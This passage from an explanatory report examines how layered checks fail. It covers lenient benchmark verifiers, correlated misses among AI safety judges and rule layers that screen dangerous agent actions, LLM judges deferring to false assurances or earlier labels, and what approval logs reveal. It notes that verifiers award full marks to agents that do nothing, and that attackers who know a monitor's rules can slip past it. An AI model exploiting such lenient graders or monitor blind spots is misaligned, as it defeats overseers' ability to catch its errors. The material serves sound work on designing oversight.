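A gate can also be too lenient from the day it goes into use. Public benchmarks for AI agents are a good place to look for this, because outsiders can run the grading programs, or verifiers, on answers they know to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks, and most of the defects it found made the verifiers too lenient.

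For the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, a language model read the marking programs for 82 tasks and reported possible defects, and a second model tried to refute each report. Of the 158 reports that survived, 91 described marking that was too lenient and 29 described marking that was too strict. The researchers then ran test answers through the programs where they could, and confirmed defects in 27 tasks. One program gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passed a survival analysis whose survival times were random numbers, because the program only searched the code for five text patterns.

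The researchers also removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions for DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. This test could detect only grading that was too lenient, so it does not show which kind of error is more common.

The audit of τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, found that the verifiers never rejected a correct variation of the reference solution, but in 33 of 146 tasks they accepted at least one answer that was slightly wrong. In another 23, they gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The correct outcome in those tasks was an unchanged database, and the verifiers checked only that, so they could not distinguish an agent that had handled the request properly from one that had ignored it.

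Unlike the other five benchmarks, MCP-Atlas wrongly failed more answers than it wrongly passed. Its judge is a language model instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value. In 500 tasks, the judge wrongly failed 100 answers that were 4% off and wrongly passed 40 that were 6% off.

Yin and colleagues found that verifiers AI systems write for themselves also tend to be too strict. On one set of 33 programming tasks, the verifiers written by their system, Veritas, accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmarks' developers had probably fixed this fault in their own verifiers before release, since running the reference solution exposes it immediately. To find a lenient verifier, someone has to deliberately write a wrong answer and check whether the verifier accepts it.

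## Chains of checkers: shared blind spots and deference

In a chain of checkers, a stage's added value is the share of defective items it rejects out of those that all the other stages pass. The engineer in the earlier example, who copied the judge's verdicts, had an added value of zero.

A stage's added value is the effect of adding or removing it while the other stages stay in place. Two identical checkers each have an added value of zero, because neither catches anything that the other misses, but a team that removed both would lose everything they caught.

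A good checker can add little value because it shares blind spots with the other stages, even if it never sees their verdicts. It can also defer, meaning that seeing an earlier verdict moves its own towards it.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

The usual argument for layers of checking is that their failure rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. With the ten safeguards, the risk of harm is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, which is ten times the risk with the single safeguard.

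For two checkers, the joint miss rate is always

joint miss rate = m₁ × (share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses)

where m₁ is the first checker's miss rate. Multiplication replaces the share in brackets with m₂, the second checker's overall miss rate. This is correct only if the second checker does as well on defects that got past the first as it does on defects in general. If a judge misses 20% of defects and an engineer misses 30%, multiplication gives 6%. The real figure could be anything from zero, if they never miss the same defect, to 20%, if the engineer misses everything the judge misses.

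Checkers that never communicate can still miss the same items, because some defects are harder to spot than others. Suppose two checkers each miss 2% of the easier half of defects and 38% of the harder half. Each misses 20% overall, so multiplying their overall miss rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 4%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, the real rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², or 7.2%. In general, when two checkers find the same items hard, the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across items. Yang notes that Eckhardt and Lee used similar reasoning to explain why separately developed programs fail on the same inputs.

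False rejections accumulate along the chain. If two checkers independently reject 1.4% and 5% of sound changes, the chain rejects 6.3% of them. A checker that catches no additional errors can therefore make the pipeline worse by rejecting sound changes.

### What a rule layer adds to a judge

Yang tested the multiplication argument on 560 dangerous agent actions. A judge running on Claude Opus missed 59 of them, a judge running on Claude Haiku also missed 59, and a layer of text-matching rules missed 75. These counts treat a referral to a person as a catch. Combining the Opus judge with each of the other two gives:

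| Added to the Opus judge | Its own miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 88% (52 of 59) |
| Haiku judge | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 51% (30 of 59) |

On its own, the Haiku judge caught more dangerous actions than the rule layer. But it also missed about half of what the Opus judge missed, so it added much less.

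Yang converts this overlap into an effective number of layers, n. If n independent layers each miss a share g of defects, together they miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the observed joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. The two judges together are worth 1.3 independent layers. The same calculation gives about 2.1 for the Opus judge and the rule layer. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.2 to 1.5 for the two judges and 1.7 to 2.5 for the judge and the rules.

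Using judges from different companies did not help much. Pairing GPT-5.5 with a DeepSeek model gave 1.26 effective layers if referrals count as misses.

A stage's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the pipeline. On the same stricter count, extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had missed.

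The study's four main judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, and the rule layer caught 17 of them. Each judge caught a smaller share of the dangerous actions that the other three missed: 0 of 19, 3 of 22, 6 of 25 and 13 of 32.

These results come from a rule layer that its developers had tuned or patched on most of the actions. Independence does not help much when a layer is weak, and on unfamiliar material the rules let through about half of what the checker paired with them missed. On the other team's shell scripts, where every checker missed most cases, the overlap in misses between rules and judges was about midway between complete overlap and independence. Even in the main data, there were too few joint misses to establish independence. Nobody was trying to evade the checkers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

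Some pairs of safety monitors also miss about as many requests together as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs on 344 requests that the underlying model answered in at least some versions. Gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard both missed 190 of them, against a prediction of 192. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed 163, against a prediction of 149.

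The second of those pairs also shows how a stack can look better just because it is stricter. When WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each kept its own threshold, the pair missed only 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless ones. The figure of 163 applies after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the pair flagged at most 1% of harmless requests, the limit for a single monitor. The study's title points to a related problem. A monitor that mostly catches requests the model would refuse anyway adds little to a chain that includes the model.

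### Why the scoring of referrals changes the result

In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 referred 47 dangerous actions to people, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the 26 actions that the three Claude judges missed, an added value of 81%. Eight of those 21 catches were referrals. If a referral counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 32, or 41%.

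The scoring also affected whether GPT-5.5 seemed independent of the other judges. Its errors appeared only weakly related to the Claude judges' errors when referrals counted as catches, because this removed many of its misses, including those it shared with them. When referrals counted as misses, GPT-5.5 seemed about as independent as any other judge.

The study had no human reviewers, so it cannot show how many of the referred actions people would catch. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, GPT-5.5's overall miss rate would be 8.7%, not far below the 9.8% it would have if nobody answered the referrals.

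### How many votes a panel is worth

Some pipelines put several judges on a panel and follow the majority. An extra judge can then help outvote a better one, so shared errors matter differently than in a chain where any stage can reject. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

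To measure the overlap, Kohli recorded whether each judge was right or wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by this factor gives the effective number of votes:

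k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. Removing one judge at a time raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

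Sampling the same judge several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen models on one benchmark. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. For the smallest model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

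More capable judges can have more errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave five small open models two different prompts each, making ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges' average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their average error correlation was 0.56. Although they came from different companies, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

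More effective votes do not guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with the five small ones, the panel was worth 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was worth only 1.4 effective votes but was right 93.3% of the time. The accuracy of each judge still matters, because several weak judges can outvote a good one.

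A low average correlation is also not enough to make a panel's approval trustworthy, because a group of judges may still fail together. In one simulation, Hossain and colleagues picked items where the judges most sensitive to response order strongly backed one answer, then relabelled that answer as wrong. When they did this to a fifth of the items, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Only 79% of the decisions supported by at least three-quarters of the judges were right. The researchers created this pattern deliberately, so the result does not show how common such groups are.

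### Hard items or a shared weakness

Two judges might miss the same defect because it is hard for any checker to find, or because similar training gave them the same weakness. Adding a different kind of checker could help immediately if the judges share a weakness, but if the evidence needed to find the defect is missing, it will not help until someone supplies that evidence.

Separating shared weaknesses from item difficulty requires a measure of difficulty, and the result depends on whose errors that measure uses. Yang first used the errors of the other judges and attributed 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty. Including the rule layer's errors lowered that share to between 32% and 48%. If all the judges share a weakness, a measure based only on their errors counts that weakness as difficulty. But the rules fail for different reasons than the judges do, so including the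 rules' errors can understate how hard an item is for a judge.

The panel studies have the same problem. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges. But an item people agree on can still be hard for every language model. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation among frontier models hardly changed when they adjusted for the small models' errors. Those errors had little in common with the frontier models' errors, though, so they were a poor guide to which items the frontier models would find hard.

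A team can try a different kind of checker on the shared misses without first knowing what caused them. The rule layer caught 17 of the 19 dangerous actions that all four judges missed, so those 17 were not hard for every kind of checker.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, each shown one dangerous command, makes it possible to calculate what people would add to a classifier. The company reported how many commands the testers and the classifier each caught, and how many only one of them caught. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

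| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 2% to 11%, which is still below 13.6%. The classifier caught 88% of the commands that the testers approved, almost the same as its overall rate of 89%.

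The joint miss rate was 10.4%, close to the 9.5% expected if the testers and the classifier missed things independently. This is weak evidence of independence, because the testers missed so much that overlap could barely raise the joint rate. Even if they had missed everything the classifier missed, the joint rate would have been only 11.0%.

The effective number of layers can mislead for the same reason. For the testers and the classifier it is 1.92, apparently almost two full layers. But complete overlap gives a value of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. In general, the lowest possible value is

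ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

which here is 1.88. The result of 1.92 is therefore closer to complete overlap than to independence.

The testers and the classifier judged the commands in parallel, and the testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so the 5.2% reflects shared blind spots without any deference. If people reviewed only commands that the classifier had already allowed, dangerous ones would be rarer and people would have more reason to trust what they saw. Both could lower the figure further. People might do better if the pipeline sent them only a few doubtful commands, but the study did not test this.

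### False assurances and false alarms

Earlier stages have already approved everything that reaches a later checker, so wrong assurances are the errors it most needs to question. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models respond to such assurances when looking for security flaws in code. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, supplied notes about the risky operations in each function.

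The researchers then falsified some notes. For vulnerable functions, a false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present and cited a specific line, which the model could read. For repaired functions, a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. Each model also saw true notes about the same operations, so differences between its verdicts reflected whether the notes were true, not just whether it had notes.

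The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a later test of seven more models, four showed significant losses of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

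The models seem to have accepted the assurances without checking them. In an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could recognise most of the false assurances, much as the AI reviewer in the over-trust experiment could correct the errors that it looked up. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, since a model can answer a false alarm by quoting the check that exists, but has to search the function to show that a check is missing.

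A single test is a poor measure of how much a model defers. False assurances did not noticeably affect qwen-plus on one set of functions, but lowered its detection rate by 11 points on another. Models that call nearly every function vulnerable are hard to sway with either kind of false note. The analyser's true notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the two configurations tested, a small benefit for the risk.

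An incomplete record can also falsely reassure a judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were up to date and missed faults when the record they received had a gap. Gemma caught at most 5 of 24 such faults, however the researchers presented the damaged record. When warned that the record was incomplete or might be wrong, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms also returned. They seem to have stopped using the record entirely instead of identifying where it was unreliable.

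### Earlier scores

A verdict can influence a later judge even without a supporting claim. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from those below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The average effect was much weaker for code reviews than for other kinds of text.

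These low scores pushed the judges towards rejection. The study's second experiment is closer to the case where a later checker fails to correct an earlier one. It used 441 business messages that an older model had sorted into three compliance categories. People had supplied the correct labels, and the older model was wrong on 222 of the messages. Including the older model's wrong label in the prompt nearly halved the share of these errors that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 21.6% to 11.3%.

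Wrong labels also created new errors. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for the messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them. The prompts with labels also differed in other details, so the labels may not account for the whole effect.

### Past approvals used as precedents

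Some systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model along with the written policy, so a past approval can influence the decision on a different item. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this on refund and claim requests chosen because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied them. Each request came with three near-identical past cases, and the researchers changed only the decisions recorded for those cases.

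Changing the decisions recorded in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33, across 65 requests under nine real policies, paraphrased for the study. In one request, a customer asked for a refund after an update removed a game's cooperative mode. With the same request and policy each time, DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the past decisions were "deny" and in all six when they were "approve".

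The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved new requests 26 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison. Correctly recorded approvals therefore did not make DeepSeek more lenient overall. It approved 44% of requests when shown three of them and 55% when shown no past cases.

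Wrongly recorded approvals were a bigger problem. DeepSeek approved 29% of requests when past cases that deserved denial were recorded as denials, and 74% when they were recorded as approvals. If an earlier checker approves cases without examining them and the system stores those decisions as precedents, the approvals can influence borderline decisions long afterwards.

The effect depends on how similar the past cases are. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points, and the true effect could have been zero. On requests not chosen as close calls, the shift was 4 points. Those tests also used near-copies of a different request, so they do not show how much a near-copy of the same request would influence a clear-cut decision.

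### Hiding verdicts and verifying claims

The most direct remedy for deference is not to show the later checker the earlier verdict. The experiment with business messages shows how much difference this can make, and how it compares with changing the instructions:

| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Errors corrected without the earlier label | Errors corrected with the wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% |
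| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Ignore earlier verdicts | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Both changes to the instructions helped, but with the label visible they only brought corrections back to roughly the level the standard prompt achieved with the label hidden. Hiding the label and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best. However, on messages the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy was lower with step-by-step reasoning (68%) than without it (76%).

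Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts worked better on messages the older model had classified correctly, where the wrong label no longer reduced average accuracy. But on a separate scoring task, neither that instruction nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out irrelevant information about earlier evaluations wherever the workflow allows.

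A later reviewer that cannot see an earlier stage's verdict can still know that the stage exists, and may therefore expect few defects and check less. Leaving out the earlier stage's findings can also remove useful evidence. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the analyser's notes, detection of vulnerable functions fell by 10 points in the cases where those assurances had been true.

They looked for a way to keep the notes without the model deferring to them. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions. On a second set, the gain was about 8 points and could have been due to chance. Printing the source line that each note cited did not help, even though the line contradicted the false note. Asking the model to reach a verdict before it saw the notes did little against false assurances.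 Answering first also brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound trial.

The most successful method separated verification from judgement. One model call checked each claim against the code. A second call did the audit, using one list of confirmed notes and another of claims that the code contradicted. In development tests, showing the contradicted claims raised detection by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6.

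Liu and Gao then tested this method once on 300 new pairs of functions. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the detection rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by about 5 points with true notes, but both changes could have been due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls to the model, although the verification call is short.

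Verifying stored decisions before reusing them had more mixed results. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then showed the new decision in place of the stored one. They had planned to count the method a success if it reduced the shift caused by wrong labels by at least 70%. When a random quarter of the stored labels were wrong, the estimated reduction was between 31% and 50%, partly because the verifying model also made errors.

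A later analysis was more favourable. It measured how far decisions moved towards the wrong labels, compared with decisions based on a correct store. When the researchers concentrated the errors in the cases the system was most likely to retrieve, stored labels shifted decisions by 40 points. Verifying the labels reduced the shift to 5–10 points, and showing the past cases without labels reduced it to 17. When the errors were random, removing the labels worked about as well as verifying them and needed no extra model calls.

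## What approval rates and review times can show

Most pipelines log every verdict, along with who gave it and when. The log alone is not enough to calculate a checker's detection rate, d, but the log and a rough outside estimate of the defect rate, q, are sometimes enough to show that d must be low.

### A ceiling on detection

A checker's rejections include the defects it caught, which make up a share qd of all items, and any sound items it wrongly rejected. The caught defects cannot outnumber the rejections. If the checker rejects a share r of all items, then qd is at most r, and

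d ≤ r/q

Suppose 10% of changes are defective and a checker rejects 3% of all changes. Even if every rejection is correct, its detection rate is at most 30%, so at least 70% of defective changes get through. Its discrimination, J, is therefore at most 0.30.

The ceiling helps only when the checker rejects fewer items than are defective. At a defect rate of 2%, the same log gives a ceiling of 150%, which rules out nothing. Long runs of approvals don't show whether a checker is careful either. Any checker that approves 97% of items at a steady rate has about a 5% chance of approving the next 100, whether it chooses its rejections carefully or at random. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests a second inspection when a reviewer approves many changes in a row, but this rule would flag both kinds of checker equally often.

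The rejection count must also be complete. At Bashi AI, reviewers formally requested changes on 18 of the 344 changes merged in the last weeks of the study (5.2%). If a fifth of the 344 had been defective, the ceiling would be 26%. Manji also describes two approvals, given just after the study period, in which an engineer asked for a fix as a precondition. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A ceiling based on formal requests would therefore understate how many problems the engineer noticed, but not how many the gate stopped.

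### Comparing two batches

The approval-rate formula, a = 1 − f − qJ, offers a way to estimate J without knowing which individual items were defective. It requires two batches with different defect rates, q₁ and q₂. Subtracting one batch's formula from the other's removes the false rejection rate, f:

a₁ − a₂ = (q₂ − q₁)J

J = (a₁ − a₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

Suppose 2% of one coding agent's changes are defective and 12% of another's. Checker A, which catches 80% of defects, approves 97.0% of the first batch and 89.1% of the second. Dividing this 7.9-point gap by the 10-point difference in defect rates gives a J of 0.79. Checker B, which rejects 3% of changes at random, approves 97% of both batches, so its J is zero. A team that knows only which batch is worse cannot calculate J, but should still be suspicious if the checker does not approve less of that batch.

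The batches need to be large and have clearly different defect rates. With 500 changes in each, chance alone could put Checker B's estimated J anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. If the defect rates differed by only two percentage points, the margin would be about 1 in either direction, which would make the estimate useless.

The test also assumes that d and f are the same in both batches. A reviewer who always sends back the worst-looking 3% of changes would violate this assumption. In the first batch, the reviewer might catch 80% of the defects, as Checker A does. In the second, the reviewer catches only a quarter of them, even if every rejected change is defective. Approval stays at 97%, so the test gives a J of zero, although the true values are 0.79 in the first batch and 0.25 in the second.

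A vacuous checker can also pass. Suppose it rejects any change above a certain length, and length is unrelated to defects within either batch. If 10.9% of the worse agent's changes exceed the limit, compared with 3% of the better agent's, approval falls exactly as it does for Checker A. Comparing changes of similar length would expose this checker, but a team can only match the batches on differences it has thought of.

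### Denials signed in seconds

A review can be too short to be real, because nobody can weigh evidence in less time than it takes to read it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm flagged claims where the procedure did not match the diagnosis on a company list, and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

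In this system, a doctor signs off on each proposed denial and should catch claims that Cigna ought to pay. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. If they were right, the doctors could not have caught errors that only the records would reveal. This is strong evidence that approval was vacuous for such errors, but it does not show that the denials were wrong. A doctor who helped create the system said that it simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

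Cigna disputes the account. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors could review claims efficiently by relying on evidence-based coverage policies. Applying a settled policy to two codes can be quick, but if the algorithm has already done so, a doctor who repeats the comparison adds little beyond catching software errors.

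Congress and several regulators began inquiries, and patients sued. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let others proceed, including a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to policyholders, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gave a trial date of 30 November 2027.

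Reading time can also mislead when the log records only the final click. On 14 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight related changes, totalling 1,325 changed lines, within ten minutes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline of no more than 200 lines of code an hour, and at that pace the changes would take more than six hours to read. Each approval carried a written review of between 459 and 870 characters. The engineer told Manji that AI agents read the code and drafted such reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings. The timestamps do not show how long that took or when it happened.

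Some approvals should take almost no time. At Bashi AI, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals because the change had been updated after it was approved. In 29 of those cases, the update only brought in the latest version of the main branch. The engineer described approving an unchanged piece of work again as "close to zero effort".

### Logs of AI-written code

Yu and colleagues examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people in 2025. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

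The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If reviewers' error rates stayed the same, the agents' defect rate must have fallen by at least 14.5 points under the two-batch formula, because J cannot exceed 1. If only formal requests for changes count as rejections, a fall of 5.6 points could be enough. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, so an improvement of that size is possible.

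The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours over the same period. These figures include time in the queue, so the increase does not show that reviewers took more care.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agent-written changes merged with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. Approval rates could still have risen despite this apparently opposite trend, since they measure what reviewers decided rather than whether anyone reviewed a change. If people began to review routine changes that they had previously merged unread, approval rates could rise just because the reviewed changes were easier.

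Measured review rates also depend on which projects are included and how review is defined. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes had no recorded review. But in projects where the researchers could compare agent-written and human-written changes, 71% of agent-written changes had a review, against 65% of human-written ones. Most of those reviews came only from AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

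A missing review may mean only that the work was easy. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests this explanation for the 79% of merged changes made by people with AI help that received no outside review or comment. Fast merging is also ambiguous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agent-written changes faster than human-written ones in every quarter studied, but also commented on them more. The overall differences were tiny.

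Reviewers may also do more of their checking outside the review page when the code is AI-written. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they spent on each. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes an automated system, meant to speed up review, that has reviewed more than 535,000 low-risk changes. Their median review time was 35% below that of human-reviewed changes. A log that mixed automated and human reviews would make human reviewers look more hurried than they were.

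### Position, risk and reversals

Rising approval during a session may be a sign of habituation, like the falling detection among Anthropic's testers, or it may occur because the agent asks for its riskiest permissions early and routine ones later. Comparing each reviewer's early and late approvals controls for differences between reviewers, but only randomizing the order of items would rule out differences between early and late items.

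Reviewers should usually approve risky items less often if those items are more often defective, which they may not be if their authors take more care over them. Other influences can also outweigh the effect of risk. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians accepted 70% of painkiller warnings for patients whose bodies broke the drug down poorly and 61% for those with a milder form of the problem. Acceptance varied much more between specialties, from 96% in emergency medicine to 43% in rheumatology. A reviewer can also respond strongly to risk without telling good items from bad ones. The permission gate tested by Ji and colleagues was stricter on high-impact systems, but on those systems it blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones.

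Appeals can expose wrong rejections, but only in the cases people appeal. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. If every appeal decision was correct, at least 16% of the refusals were wrong. The true share could be as high as 96%, because patients did not appeal the other four-fifths.

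Those refusals were not PXDX denials, for which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some bring new evidence, so a successful appeal does not always mean the first reviewer was careless. At an ordinary release gate, reversals do not reveal missed defects, because authors have no reason to appeal an approval.

### Reasons that fit any item

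Written reasons seem to be better evidence that someone looked at an item, but many would fit almost any item. In their hospital study *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that the most common reason for dismissing a warning was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors had to pick a reason from a list and often chose "Will review chart". A stock reason can still be true, and a list may offer nothing more specific.

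A shuffle test measures how closely the reasons in a review fit the change being reviewed. Someone takes 50 written reviews and pairs each with a review of a different but similar change. An independent reader sees each change with both reviews, in random order and with names and file paths removed, and picks the review that was written for it. A reader who is guessing would be right about 25 times, and would get 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. A score near 25 suggests that the reasons contain little that is specific to each change.

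The same idea works for verdicts. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 of 1,000 changes, and a security scanner whose results the reviewer never saw has flagged 100 of the 1,000. If 12 of the rejected changes have a flag, the verdicts are related to whatever the scanner detects, because shuffling them at random would put only about three rejections on flagged changes. If only about three of the rejected changes have a flag, the verdicts match the scanner's results no better than shuffled verdicts would. This is a version of the two-batch test, with flagged and unflagged changes as the batches, and its usefulness is limited by the quality of the scanner.

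Written reasons that pass the test depend on the item, but the verdict may still not depend on whether the item has a defect. An accurate summary of the code would pass without containing any judgement of it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words, which would make stock phrases harder to use. But a language model can write a specific, fluent reason for approving a change that nobody has examined.

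### When people override almost every alert

Some checkers reject nearly everything. When a doctor prescribes drugs that may interact badly, hospital software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. Doctors in a study by Alanazi and colleagues overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. If we treat each alert as an item, a false alarm as a defect, and an override as a rejection, a doctor who overrides every alert has a J of zero.

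A low acceptance rate also limits the share of valid alerts that reviewers can have heeded. The physicians accepted 7.7% of alerts, so if 30% of the alerts were valid, they heeded at most 26% of the valid ones. If only 5% were valid, they could have heeded every valid one.

Overriding an alert is often the right response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that appears if a doctor starts checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one combination of blood thinners produced half of the 38,409 alerts rated "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of these 38,409 alerts, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

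If those reviewed overrides were typical and each recommendation marked a valid alert, prescribers wrongly overrode about 2.8% of all alerts. They accepted 11.8%. The share of valid alerts they accepted could therefore be anywhere from zero, if no accepted alert was valid, to 81%, if all were. Narrowing that range requires reviewing a sample of the accepted alerts as well as the overrides.

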